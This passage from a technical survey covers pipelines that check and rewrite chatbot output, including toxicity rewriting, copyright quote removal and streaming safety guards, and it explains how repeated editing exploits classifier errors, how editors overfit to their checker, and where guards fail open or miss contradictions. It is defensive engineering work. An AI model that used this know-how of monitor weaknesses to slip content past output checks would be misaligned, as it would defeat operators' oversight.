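Another round of editing can make a text worse, for example if it removes the insult but also changes the refund period. A loop therefore needs a rule for when a new version may replace the old one.

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, use such a rule to rewrite English passages for a target reading level. A new version replaces the current one only if it keeps enough of the source's content and either reaches the target or moves closer to it. Otherwise the program discards it and tries a different kind of edit, for up to five rounds. It measures content as follows:

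$$\text{Fidelity} = 0.45R_e + 0.35R_n + 0.20R_k$$

The three terms are the shares of the source's named entities, numbers and main keywords that the new version keeps, and the score must be at least 0.72. If an edit of the refund sentence changes 30 to 14, the share of numbers kept is zero, so the score can't exceed 0.65 and the program rejects the edit. But "you can't get a refund within 30 days" keeps the number and the keywords, so it would probably pass. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rule detects missing content but not altered facts.

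Their loop brought 92.5% to 98.8% of passages into the target range, depending on the model, in fewer than two rounds on average. A single prompt succeeded 21% to 32% of the time, though it had to write each passage from scratch. The researchers warn that the high figures are close to circular, because the loop keeps editing until it satisfies the same formula that measures success. The result is good evidence that a program can enforce a rule it can compute, but not that people find the passages easier to read.

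*AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to toxic text in English, Chinese and Korean. A detector marks the toxic spans, and a small language model rewrites the text. The detector then checks the rewrite against one threshold for toxicity and another for similarity to the original. If the rewrite fails either check, the language model criticises and revises its own output, for up to three rounds.

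In one comparison, these revisions lowered the toxicity score from 0.35 to 0.25 and BERTScore from 0.90 to 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same outputs slightly higher for similarity in meaning after revision, so the small drop in BERTScore may not matter. But Park and colleagues tracked results round by round and found that further rounds could lower toxicity but preserve less of the meaning.

A similarity threshold doesn't reliably catch reversals of meaning. AEGIS edited a Chinese sentence that called disabled people "a burden to society" so that it called them "a part of society". The two sentences share most of their words, so their embedding-based similarity score will probably be high, even though the edited sentence no longer makes the writer's claim.

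### BloomScrub

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, which removes long quotations of copyrighted text from a model's output. Its checker can't miss an indexed quotation of the set length, so BloomScrub can offer a guarantee that a learned classifier can't.

The checker is a Bloom filter, the compact index mentioned earlier for finding copied text. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the string into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the string was never stored. If all are 1, it probably was, although other strings may have set those bits.

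BloomScrub stores every run of 25 characters in the protected articles, after standardising spacing, punctuation and capitals. It then looks up every such run in the draft and joins consecutive matches into one quote. If the draft and an article both contained the words "you can still get a refund within 30 days", the program would find 17 matching runs and report a quote of 41 characters. With a limit of 50, it would leave the sentence unchanged.

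If the longest quote reaches the limit, a language model paraphrases the whole response. The prompt includes the longest quote, with instructions to rewrite that part completely and preserve the meaning of the response. The program then scans the new version and repeats the process until every quote is below the limit or it has made five rewrites. Each prompt singles out only one quote, so a response with several long quotes may need several rounds.

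The published algorithm scans the text before each rewrite but not after the last one. With abstention on, it refuses even when the last rewrite removed the quote, which is safe but wasteful. With abstention off, it can release text it has never scanned. An operator who builds this loop should add a final scan.

To create a hard test, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 New York Times articles and another on 10,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They then gave each model the openings of those articles to continue. About 20% of the unedited responses contained a quote of more than 100 characters. Rewriting with an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B nearly eliminated quotes of that length. The table shows the share of responses that still had a quote of more than 50 characters.

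| Method | New York Times | CNN and Daily Mail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting without naming the quote | 16.8% | 12.1% |
| Rewriting with the longest quote named | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| The same, with abstention | 0% | 0% |

Naming the quote to the editor removed about a third of the remaining cases in one collection and more than half in the other, with no loss of relevance. This result supports giving the editor locations more strongly than some of the toxicity results do, probably because the locations are exact.

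Abstention lowered the average relevance score from 2.9 to 2.6 for the New York Times and from 3.3 to 3.1 for the other collection, on a scale of 1 to 5. Most of this loss probably comes from the refusals, since a refusal doesn't continue the article. The score for avoiding invented facts rose slightly for the same reason.

Some of those refusals protect nobody because they are triggered by long names. Many of the quotes that remained after rewriting contained such names, including "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long. A response that uses the full name will be refused even if the rest of it is original. An operator could permit a list of names, but the guarantee would then no longer cover them.

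Repeated paraphrasing can also change the facts. In one published example, a fragment mentions an Iraqi official's "chemical nickname", and after two rewrites the text calls the official an "infamous chemical engineer". The second prompt identified a quote about a trial over a poison gas attack, and the model removed the quote by deleting any mention of the trial. The model also completed an unfinished sentence with invented reasons for a delay in the execution. The quote checker would not flag any of these changes.

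With abstention, BloomScrub certifies that no released response contains a verbatim quote longer than the limit from the indexed articles. The certificate doesn't cover works outside the index or anything that isn't verbatim. A response could retell an article sentence by sentence in new words and still pass. It could also copy 49 characters, change the next one, and copy another 49. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe removing direct quotations as necessary but not sufficient for reducing copyright risk.

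### Repeating until the checker makes a mistake

Most unwanted content cannot be defined exactly, as a 50-character quote can, so the checker has to be a classifier, which sometimes passes bad texts. Repeating the edit until the text passes is therefore partly a search for texts that the classifier wrongly passes.

Suppose a pipeline has 1,000 insulting drafts to fix, and its checker passes 90% of good edits and 5% of bad ones. For 800 of the drafts, 60% of the editor's attempts are good. The other 200 can't be fixed, so every attempt is bad. The next table shows what happens if the pipeline releases the first edit that passes and refuses when it runs out of attempts.

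| Maximum attempts | Good edits released | Bad edits released | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 432 | 26 | 542 |
| 2 | 622 | 43 | 335 |
| 5 | 759 | 73 | 168 |
| 10 | 771 | 109 | 120 |
| 20 | 771 | 157 | 72 |

The first few attempts help a lot, but raising the limit from 5 to 20 adds 84 bad releases and only 12 good ones. This is because about 155 of the 168 drafts that remain after five failures are beyond repair. The chance of wrongly releasing a draft that is beyond repair grows from 5% with one attempt to 23% with five and 64% with twenty.

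The figures come from a short formula. Write *g* for the chance that a single attempt produces a good edit that passes, and *b* for the chance that it produces a bad edit that passes. For one draft and a maximum of *n* attempts,

$$P(\text{bad release}) = \frac{b}{g+b}\left(1-(1-g-b)^n\right)$$

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the matching formula for good releases, with *g* as the numerator. The bracketed term approaches 1 as the number of attempts increases, so the chance of a good release can never exceed *g*/(*g* + *b*), however much computation the operator uses. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is more realistic for an editor that starts again from the draft each time than for one that keeps revising its last version.

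*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same limit in terms of odds. One check multiplies the odds that a text is good by at most the ratio of the two pass rates. In the example, that ratio is 90/5, or 18, so odds of 3 to 2 for the repairable drafts become 27 to 1. The odds for the other drafts remain zero because they start at zero.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer code. They had models write up to 200 solutions to each programming problem, took the first that passed a basic set of tests, and checked it with more thorough tests. When they subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for weak models with a high penalty it was sometimes zero. Problems that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and a solution that passed the basic tests on those problems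 was more likely to be wrong.

An operator can use the same calculation to limit the number of attempts in an editing loop. In the example, the pipeline should stop after five attempts if a bad release does as much harm as a good one does good, and after two if the harm is eight times as great. The operator can estimate the numbers by having people read a sample of released edits and recording how many attempts each one took. Extra attempts also take time and money, which favors a lower limit.

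The danger is greater when the editor uses the checker's scores to choose its words. The energy-guided editor in LASER-EDIT ranks its candidates with the same model that later checks the edit. Son and colleagues report that LASER-EDIT's energy model rated 66% of the contradictory sets of sentences consistent after editing, while GPT-5 mini rated only 41% consistent.

Son and colleagues consider the two judges highly consistent overall and note earlier work in which energy models judged such sets more accurately than language models. Even so, overfitting to the checker is a more likely explanation for the large gap than GPT-5 mini being too strict, because the gap appears only for the editor that chose its words by the energy model's scores. For sets that Qwen2.5-7B edited using the energy model's locations, the energy model gave the lower figure, 16% compared with GPT-5 mini's 21%. On the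 simpler question-and-answer sets, the judges gave almost the same result, 99% and 97%, so optimising against a checker doesn't always produce a false success.

### Using a separate checker

An operator can use one model to guide the editing and another to approve or reject the result for release. In the example, a bad edit passes a single checker within twenty attempts for 64% of the unrepairable drafts. If a second checker also passes 5% of bad edits and its mistakes are independent of the first's, only 0.25% of bad edits pass both, and the share of drafts falls to 5%. But if 60% of the bad edits that pass one checker also pass the other, the share falls only to 46%.

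Different checkers can share mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Toxicity classifiers may share mistakes more or less often, but they are frequently trained on similar data. Son and colleagues trained their toxicity model on comments published by Jigsaw, the Google company behind Perspective API. They then used Perspective API as the outside judge, so the two could easily miss the same insults.

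Running the same checker several times is a poor substitute for adding a different one. An ordinary classifier gives the same text the same score every time. A language model's judgment may vary between runs, so a majority vote can remove some random errors, but it can also reinforce a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Suppose a judge passes each good edit 90% of the time. It passes half of the bad edits 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so it passes bad edits 40% of the time on average. After many votes on each edit, it passes all the good edits and half of the bad ones. If good and bad edits are equally common, the share of passed edits that are good falls from 69% to 67%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers this share whenever it raises the acceptance rate of bad texts by a larger factor than that of good texts. Real judges showed this effect on the mathematics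 problems but not on a set of science questions.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes repeatedly checking one answer from repeatedly trying new ones, which is a search and does not make the checker more reliable. It adds that repeated agreement does not justify trusting a learned judge.

A second checker is most useful if its rejections don't start another round. If they do, the pipeline ends up searching for texts that both checkers wrongly accept. If the checkers make mistakes independently, a hundred attempts would get a bad edit past both for 22% of the unrepairable drafts. If the second checker is run only on the final text and its rejection always leads to a refusal, the figure can't exceed 5%. However, the pipeline will also refuse some good edits without giving the editor another chance.

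The operator can also require a higher score from an edited text than from an untouched draft, because an edit that scores 0.9 may be the best of several hundred candidates, whereas a draft with the same score was not selected using the checker.

### Text that no edit can repair

The limit on attempts would matter less if the pipeline could recognise the hopeless drafts at the start. Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *To Paraphrase or Not*, try this with toxic comments on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. Before any rewriting, a large language model decides whether a harmless version is possible. It sets a comment aside for removal in three cases:

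- The comment is so malicious that no harmless version could keep its meaning.
- Nothing worth keeping would remain once the toxic part had gone.
- The comment is spam or gibberish.

The system rewrites the remaining comments, and a toxicity classifier checks the results. If a rewrite fails, the system prompts the language model to judge again whether the comment can be repaired, and includes the model's earlier reasons and failed attempts in the prompt.

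In one example, the comment complains that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and says that marriage doesn't require a Harvard diploma. The classifier rejects the first rewrite, which is about what "women" overvalue, and accepts the second, which is about "some individuals". The second rewrite keeps the remark about marriage but drops the complaint about women, which was the point of the comment, so it is debatable whether this counts as a repair.

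Ke and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 toxic comments from Xiaohongshu. With DeepSeek-R1 as the language model, the system successfully rewrote 73.0% of the comments it classified as repairable. The overall success rate, which also counts comments correctly set aside, was 92.3%. When asked to rewrite every comment, the same model succeeded 45.9% of the time.

These figures make the system look better at rewriting than it is. If every comment set aside counted as a success, all the failures were among the comments it tried to rewrite. Writing *d* for the share it tried,

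$$1 - 0.923 = d \times (1 - 0.730)$$

This gives *d* = 0.29, so the system set aside about 71% of the comments. It successfully rewrote only about 21% of the total, fewer than half as many as plain rewriting did. The same calculation for a version based on Llama 3.3 70B suggests that about half of the improvement from repeated attempts came from setting aside more comments.

Setting comments aside may still have been right. Plain rewriting counts as successful when the classifier finds the result harmless, even if the original message is lost. On a sample of the comments, the language model's decisions about which were repairable also agreed well with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But a success rate that rises when the system sets comments aside can't show whether it does so too readily, so an operator should report rewrites and removals separately.

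When a chatbot's draft contains nothing worth keeping, the model can start again. If the draft says only "Your plan was idiotic", the pipeline should go back to the customer's question and write a new draft from it. New drafts should count towards the maximum number of attempts, since each one raises the chance that the checker will pass a bad text.

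## What the second pass costs in compute and delay

Most drafts pass the first check, so a draft-and-edit pipeline adds little to the average amount of text the model writes. Delay is the bigger problem. A response can take more than twice as long if its draft is flagged, and users whose drafts pass may also have to wait for the check.

### The average cost

Measured in tokens, the average cost of a response is roughly

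$$C = D + A + f \times r \times W$$

Here *D* is the length of the draft, *A* is the compute needed to run the locator on it, and *f* is the share of drafts that the locator flags. A flagged draft goes through *r* rounds of editing on average, and the editor writes *W* tokens in each round. If every round succeeds with the same probability *s*, then *r* is 1/*s*.

Suppose a draft has 400 tokens, the locator flags 5% of drafts, the editor rewrites the whole text, and 80% of rewrites pass. A flagged draft then needs 1.25 rewrites on average, so editing adds an average of 0.05 × 1.25 × 400 = 25 tokens per response. The total is 425 tokens, about 6% more than without editing. But a flagged request takes 900 tokens on average, more than twice as many as an unflagged one.

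If the editor returns only the replacement for the span, say 10 tokens, editing adds less than one token to the average, and a flagged request takes about 413 tokens. The editor still has to read the draft in every round, but a language model reads much faster than it writes because it can process all the input tokens at once. An editor that returns the complete text takes as much compute as a full rewrite, even if it changes only one word. Qwen2.5-7B returned the complete text in the toxicity experiments described earlier.

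The number of rounds depends heavily on how many drafts no edit can fix. In the previous section's example, a fifth of the flagged drafts are beyond repair. With a limit of five attempts, the average is 2.3 rounds, which raises the token use of full rewrites from 25 to 46, and the unfixable drafts account for 39% of the editing. A stricter threshold also adds rounds. Zhang and colleagues found that BloomScrub needed more rewrites on average as they lowered the permitted length of a quote.

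The locator runs on every response, so its size matters even though it writes no text. The arithmetic for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If the chatbot has 8 billion parameters, running a 110-million-parameter locator over 400 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as generating 5.5 tokens of the draft. A 4-billion-parameter locator takes as much as generating 200 tokens, which is eight times the arithmetic of all the rewriting.

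### Measured speeds

An energy-guided editor scores hundreds of candidates before writing a few tokens, so counting generated tokens misses most of its computation. Son and colleagues timed their editors on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, with one text at a time. They calculated speed by dividing the number of tokens in the final text by the total time.

| Method | Toxicity, tokens per second | Contradictions, tokens per second |
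| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy model locates, Qwen edits | 13.99 | 11.15 |
| Qwen locates, then edits | 12.35 | 7.67 |
| Energy-guided editor with smoothing | 3.21 | 3.10 |
| Mix and Match | 0.06 | 0.21 |

At the speeds listed for toxicity, a 150-token passage takes 11 seconds with an energy model and Qwen, 47 seconds with the energy-guided editor, and about 40 minutes with Mix and Match. A production server would have faster hardware and handle many requests together, so the ratios are more useful than the speeds. The small gap between the first two rows for toxicity shows that a very fast locator saves little time when the editor is slow.

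Son and colleagues give a formula for how the running time grows with the settings:

$$\text{Energy-guided: } O\left(\frac{m \, l \, k \, n_b}{B} N\right) \qquad \text{Large language model: } O(L N)$$

The search writes up to *m* tokens per gap, and the locator marks up to *l* tokens. The search considers *k* candidates for each mask and keeps the best *n_b* versions. The energy model scores *B* candidates at once, *N* is the number of rounds, and *L* is the length of the text. The *O* notation leaves out constant factors, such as the time each step takes.

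For toxicity, *m l k n_b* is 3 × 7 × 10 × 5, or 1,050, and Qwen was faster. For the contradictory sets of questions and answers, where most answers are a single token, the product is only 1 × 1 × 5 × 5, or 25. There the energy-guided editor, without smoothing, processed 466 tokens per second, 12 times as many as Qwen, which had to write out the whole set again to change one answer. For the contradictory sets of sentences, the product is 1,200, and Qwen was again faster. The energy-guided editor therefore makes the most sense when the replacement is a single word or number in a long text.

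### Waiting for the whole draft

Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it, so the user can start reading almost at once. At 80 tokens a second, a model takes five seconds to write a 400-token draft. If the pipeline has to check the whole draft before showing any of it, the user waits at least that long for the first word. Samplers that backtrack while writing would make the draft itself slower.

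The table shows the waits for the example above, leaving out the time that the locator and editor spend reading.

| Share of requests | Rounds of editing | Wait with full rewrites | Wait with span edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0 | 5 s | 5 s |
| 4% | 1 | 10 s | 5.1 s |
| 0.8% | 2 | 15 s | 5.3 s |
| 0.2% | 3 or more | 20 s or more | 5.4 s or more |

With full rewrites, users wait 5.3 seconds on average, but one in a hundred waits at least 15. Span edits nearly remove these long waits, but they can't shorten the first five seconds. The pipeline can shorten those only by checking the text while the model is still writing it.

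### Checking sentence by sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a response one sentence at a time. A buffer holds each sentence until a guard model has read it together with everything before it. Meanwhile, the chatbot writes the next sentence into the buffer, so the text the user sees is always about one sentence behind what the chatbot has written.

Each check except the last causes no extra delay, as long as it takes less time than writing the next piece of the response. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying recorded responses, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces. Each check took 36 milliseconds, while a 10-token piece takes 125 milliseconds to write at 80 tokens a second. Running the checks while the chatbot kept writing therefore added only the 36 milliseconds of the final check, while pausing the chatbot for every check added 576 milliseconds. At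 320 tokens a second, a piece takes less time to write than to check, and the overlapped version added about 103 milliseconds.

A single check at the end also adds 36 milliseconds, but the user sees nothing until it finishes. Checking each sentence separately lets the first words of the 400-token answer appear after about 0.16 seconds instead of five. These figures are simulated, and on a busy server the checks may have to queue.

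Checking sentence by sentence also takes more computation. If the guard rereads all the text so far at each check, it reads 8,200 tokens to check a 400-token answer in 40 pieces. A server can avoid most of this by storing its earlier computations.

A draft-and-edit pipeline could edit a flagged sentence while it is still in the buffer. People read about four words a second, so a user with 80 unread tokens on the screen has roughly 15 seconds of reading left and may not notice a pause. Users are more likely to notice a pause when the pipeline edits the opening sentence, because they have nothing to read yet.

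The chatbot may write another sentence that refers to the insult before the edit is finished. It can instead wait for the edit and continue from the new wording, as in ScoPE, an earlier system that edits each block of text before the model writes the next. Son and colleagues point out that the response then drifts from what the model would have written on its own.

### Scoring every token

Checking can be faster still if a classifier scores each token as it arrives. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming classifier that labels every new token safe, unsafe or controversial, so the surrounding software can interrupt the response immediately. For example, it can flag "idiotic" before the chatbot has written "but". However, it has to label each token without the words that follow, so it can't use "the frozen program" as context when it labels "kill".

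An editor working at this speed also loses the text to the right of the gap, including the "but" that counts against "wonderful".

Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard, their sentence-level guard, with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on five benchmarks. On average, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, compared with 69.6% for Qwen3Guard. SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point during the response, compared with 9.3% for Qwen3Guard.

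This is only weak evidence that sentences are a better unit than tokens, because SentGuard's training included many partial responses. When Yu and colleagues trained it only on complete responses, the share it caught within two sentences on one benchmark fell from 89% to 61%, compared with 53% for Qwen3Guard.

Even SentGuard's false alarms would add substantial computation. If 95% of drafts are acceptable and the guard wrongly flags 7.4% of those, false alarms outnumber the bad drafts and raise the share flagged from 5% to about 12%. Rewriting every flagged draft in full then adds 60 tokens to the average response. The false alarm rate should be lower in ordinary use, because several of the benchmarks contain harmless requests that look dangerous.

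Early detection can also save computation. SentGuard flagged unsafe responses after reading between 5% and 27% of their tokens, depending on the benchmark, and stopping there would have saved 64 to 451 tokens per response. But an operator who wants to keep the information about refunds needs the rest of the draft, so this saving applies only to drafts the pipeline will throw away.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which predicts how harmful the rest of a response is likely to be. It can therefore interrupt earlier, and it missed fewer unsafe responses than a comparable guard that acts only after a violation appears. This approach doesn't suit editing, because the words an editor would replace don't exist yet. StreamGuard may also stop a response that would have been harmless.

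### When later text changes earlier text

Every streaming method releases some text before the model has written the rest. Suppose a shop's chatbot writes "You can still get a refund within 30 days" and, three sentences later, "All sales are final." Each sentence is acceptable alone, so a sentence-level guard releases the first. When it detects the contradiction, only the second sentence is still in the buffer. If the shop doesn't give refunds, the pipeline can't correct the false promise, and changing the second sentence to match it would make the answer consistent but wrong.

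The problem arises even with simple rules about words. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter for a commercial chatbot that checks each chunk before releasing it. A rule against the whole word "cat" matches when the text so far ends in "cat", even if the next chunk would begin with "s" and make the word "cats". The filter can therefore block a response that would have passed if "cats" had arrived in one chunk.

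Many filters carry a fixed number of characters over from one chunk to the next to detect phrases split across chunks. Frost shows that this fails for a rule such as "this word, then anything on the same line, then that word", because the gap can always be longer than the overlap. Frost's filter instead records how far each pattern has matched.

Exact rules like these cause almost no delay. A chatbot would need most of a minute to write a response of 16,384 characters. Checking one that long in 64-character chunks took 30 milliseconds in total, compared with 97 for rescanning all the text after every chunk. With 512-character chunks, rescanning was faster, at 12 milliseconds compared with 29.

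### What deployed systems do

Commercial guardrails differ in whether users can see text before it is checked. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library finishes all its checks before showing any text. It also has a streaming mode that checks text while showing it, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violations may briefly appear. Amazon Bedrock's default mode holds back each chunk until the scan is complete, while its asynchronous mode shows each chunk at once, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the user has already seen it.

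By default, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails sends each 200-token chunk to the user and then checks it together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. A violation ends the stream with an error. Operators can put the check first, but the user then waits for each chunk to fill, which takes 2.5 seconds at 80 tokens a second. The 50-token overlap is also too short to catch many contradictions. If a refund promise is at token 100 and "All sales are final" is at token 300, no check covers both.

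Kong's gateway can send text to Amazon's guardrails. Its *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* gives the example of a 50-token buffer, which fills in 0.6 seconds, and notes that smaller buffers allow faster rejection but may require more calls to the guardrail. When Bifrost, another gateway, checks output with Google's Model Armor, it holds the entire stream until the response is complete.

Some products remove text without rewriting it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists masking, which replaces text with tags such as {NAME}, but only for sensitive information. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* also lists redacting sensitive data as a use. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* describes a filter that replaces everything between two markers with a fixed message, then lets the stream continue. If the closing marker hasn't appeared after 8,192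 bytes, the filter inserts the message anyway to limit the buffer's size. Tags work well for names and addresses but would work badly for the refund sentence, since "Your plan was {INSULT}" still insults the customer.

Microsoft has a product much closer to a draft-and-edit pipeline. It compares a response with documents the operator supplies, such as the shop's refund policy, and corrects statements the documents don't support before the user sees them. According to the launch post, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), an unsupported sentence triggers a new request to the language model, which rewrites the sentence to match the document. If the document contains nothing related, the system may drop the sentence instead.

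Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* includes an example in which the service corrects an interest rate in a response from 5% to 4.5% to match the source. The correction feature is still labeled a preview. For applications where delay matters, Microsoft recommends a faster detection mode that returns a verdict without an explanation.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, for its Azure OpenAI service, states that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response carries an error message. An operator that can't risk sending an insult should have its software check for that message and withhold any response that has it.

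### Maintaining a locator for each policy

A new rule usually needs a new locator. Training one takes little computing time compared with tuning a large language model. Son and colleagues trained their toxicity model on 46,718 comments in about four hours, and their contradiction model on 1.13 million pairs of sentences in about a day and a half, each on a single graphics card. Getting labelled examples is harder. The comments came from a public collection of about two million, each rated by at least three people, but a company with its own rule about what its chatbot may say about competitors probably has no such examples.

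The operator also needs labelled examples to choose each locator's settings. Son and colleagues chose from 26 combinations of attention layer and averaging method for the sets of questions and answers alone. The chosen settings may stop working when the operator replaces the chatbot's model. Son and colleagues warn that their energy models may do worse on texts that are longer than the training examples or otherwise different from them. The operator should therefore test the locators again after changing the model, even if the rules haven't changed.

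False alarms also add up. If ten locators each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable drafts, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 9.6%. If every flagged draft is fully rewritten, these false alarms alone add about 48 tokens to the average response, nearly twice as many as editing added in the original example.

Exact rules are much easier to maintain. An operator of BloomScrub can protect another book by adding its text to the index, without retraining. Removing a book requires rebuilding the index, because different passages share the same bits. Frost keeps all the rules in one file, and a program uses that file to generate a version in a second programming language. The two versions made the same decisions in all 101,653 test cases.

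For rules that need judgment, an operator can use a prompted large language model as the locator and change the prompt whenever the rule changes. This avoids training, but every check takes more compute and time, so it works best for rules that change often or apply to few responses.

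## How edited text goes wrong and how to measure it

An edit can pass every check and still give the customer a worse answer than the draft. "Your plan was great, but you can still get a refund within 30 days" contains no insult and shares 13 of its 14 words with the draft, but it reverses the chatbot's opinion of the plan. It would still score well on most of the usual measures. Operators therefore need to know what kinds of damage editing does and which measures detect it.

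### Reversed meanings and invented facts

Editors easily turn criticism into praise, and the usual tests can miss this. The toxicity test by Son and colleagues counted two such edits of the Darwin Awards passage as successes. One changed "idiocy" to "selflessness". The other, by Mix and Match, changed the description of the stories behind the awards from "tragic and bizarre" to "tragic and inspiring".

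An edit that reverses the draft's meaning sometimes leaves a clue, such as an out-of-place "but" after "Your plan was great". A more dependable test is to give the draft and the edit to a classifier trained to recognise contradictions. If the draft was "Your plan was idiotic", a program could then reject "Your plan was great", which contradicts it, and accept "Your plan was risky", which doesn't. This test doesn't work when the edit is meant to correct a false statement, because a good edit then has to contradict the draft.

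The editor can also fill a gap with a claim that wasn't in the draft. For example, "Your plan was too late, but you can still get a refund within 30 days" is polite and fluent, but it suggests that the customer missed a deadline. Published tests can overlook this error. When Son and colleagues edited contradictory statements, they used outside classifiers to label each result as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or neither. They counted "neither" as a success, although an invented detail usually gets that label.

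An operator can reject any edit that makes a factual claim the draft or the shop's documents don't support. A simpler program can list every name, number and date in the edit that is not in the draft or the customer's message, but it would miss a phrase like "too late".

### Broken grammar and leftover references

Grammar breaks when a replacement fits the words next to the gap but not the whole passage. In one contradictory set of sentences, the energy-guided editor changed "A young redheaded woman laughs at something" to "No, a redheaded woman can't chuckle at something", which reads like a reply to a question that isn't in the text. GPT-5 mini still passed the set because it checked only for consistency. Smoothing with a large language model repairs some sentences like this, but here it only changed "something" to "anything".

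Later sentences can also refer to words that the pipeline has removed. Suppose the chatbot's next sentence is "I know that's a harsh word, but you threw away the receipt." After the pipeline replaces "idiotic" with "risky", the apology makes no sense, and the customer can guess that something is missing. The apology is polite, so it contains nothing the locator is meant to mark.

One remedy is to have a language model read the whole response after each edit, list any sentences that depend on the deleted text, and send those to the editor as well. Most published tests use single sentences or short passages with little text after the edit, so it is hard to tell how often edits leave such sentences behind.

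### Harm that survives polite wording

Suppose the draft had been "Your plan was idiotic, but you can still get a refund if you lie about the date." Replacing "idiotic" leaves advice to commit fraud. A toxicity classifier would probably pass the edited sentence. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and polite advice to lie about a date hardly fits that definition.

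Prejudice often survives editing for a similar reason. Ke and colleagues found that MaRCo produced a harmless version of only 6.2% of toxic comments from Xiaohongshu and 5.4% of toxic Jigsaw comments. Llama 3.3 70B, which rewrote whole comments, succeeded on 47.8% and 79.2%. Ke and colleagues attribute MaRCo's failures partly to toxicity that runs through the entire comment, which replacing a few words can't remove. Only the Jigsaw figure is a fair test of MaRCo, because MaRCo's models learned from English comments.

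An operator can reduce this problem by having the editor rewrite whole clauses, or by discarding the draft when the harm is its main point. Each kind of harm also needs its own check, since a classifier for insults can't be expected to detect fraud.

### Context that brings the insult back

Language models tend to continue in the tone of the text they are given, so the words around a gap can lead the editor to write the insult again. In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had older models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, continue the openings of texts. More toxic openings led to more toxic continuations. Masking the toxic parts of the openings made the continuations much less toxic and improved their quality.

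CMD, the method they built on this finding, trains a model to clean the text before continuing it. The model copies the opening with the toxic part masked, writes a cleaned version, and continues from that. The training also penalises toxic continuations. Before training, GPT-2 XL wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 80.5% of the toxic openings, and afterwards it did so for 17.0%. For harmless openings, the share fell from 25.6% to 4.2%.

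Most of CMD's advantage probably came from its extra training, and only a small part from cleaning the opening. Tang and colleagues also tested a pipeline of separate programs that masked and refilled the openings, without the extra training. Its openings were slightly less toxic than CMD's, but the most toxic of the 25 continuations scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.18 for CMD and 0.40 for GPT-2 XL with no cleaning. The published averages imply that about nine in ten openings were harmless to begin with, so there was usually little to clean.

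Refilling could also fail. In one example, a program masks "stupid" in "You are the stupid one for trying" and fills the gap with "not smart". The result is clumsy, and it is still an insult because the rest of the sentence suggests one.

Newer models have the same weakness. Qwen2.5-7B put "stupid" back into the Darwin Awards passage. In Lee, Han and Kim's 2026 tests, a diffusion model gave more harmful responses when the program left the user's prompt unmasked. An operator can weaken the effect by masking the whole clause or by removing abusive parts of the customer's message from the editor's input. The rest of the draft also needs checking, because the chatbot wrote everything after "idiotic" with that word in its context, which makes further insults more likely.

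### What the usual scores leave out

The most common measure is the success rate, the share of edits that a classifier accepts. The classifier normally scores only the edited text, so any harmless sentence counts as a success, even if it is unrelated to the original. The classifier's cut-off score can also hide failures. Qwen's edit of the Darwin Awards passage still contained "stupid" but counted as non-toxic because its score fell from 0.62 to 0.45, below the cut-off. Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. MaRCo succeeded on 5.4% of the Jigsaw comments in Ke and colleagues' test but on 70% to 82% of the texts in tests by Bhan and colleagues, who used different comments and a different classifier.

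Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency:

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Because the formula averages over the tokens, one broken word in a long passage hardly changes the result. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. If an edit lowers one of those probabilities to 0.0001, the perplexity rises only to 5.4.

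Perplexity can improve while grammar gets worse. When Son and colleagues had Gemma 2, a small model from Google, edit its own statements, perplexity fell from 12.0 to 6.5, but the share of statements that a grammar classifier accepted fell from 98.9% to 96.5%.

BERTScore measures content preservation by matching each token of the draft with the most similar token of the edit:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i \in x}\max_{j \in y}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

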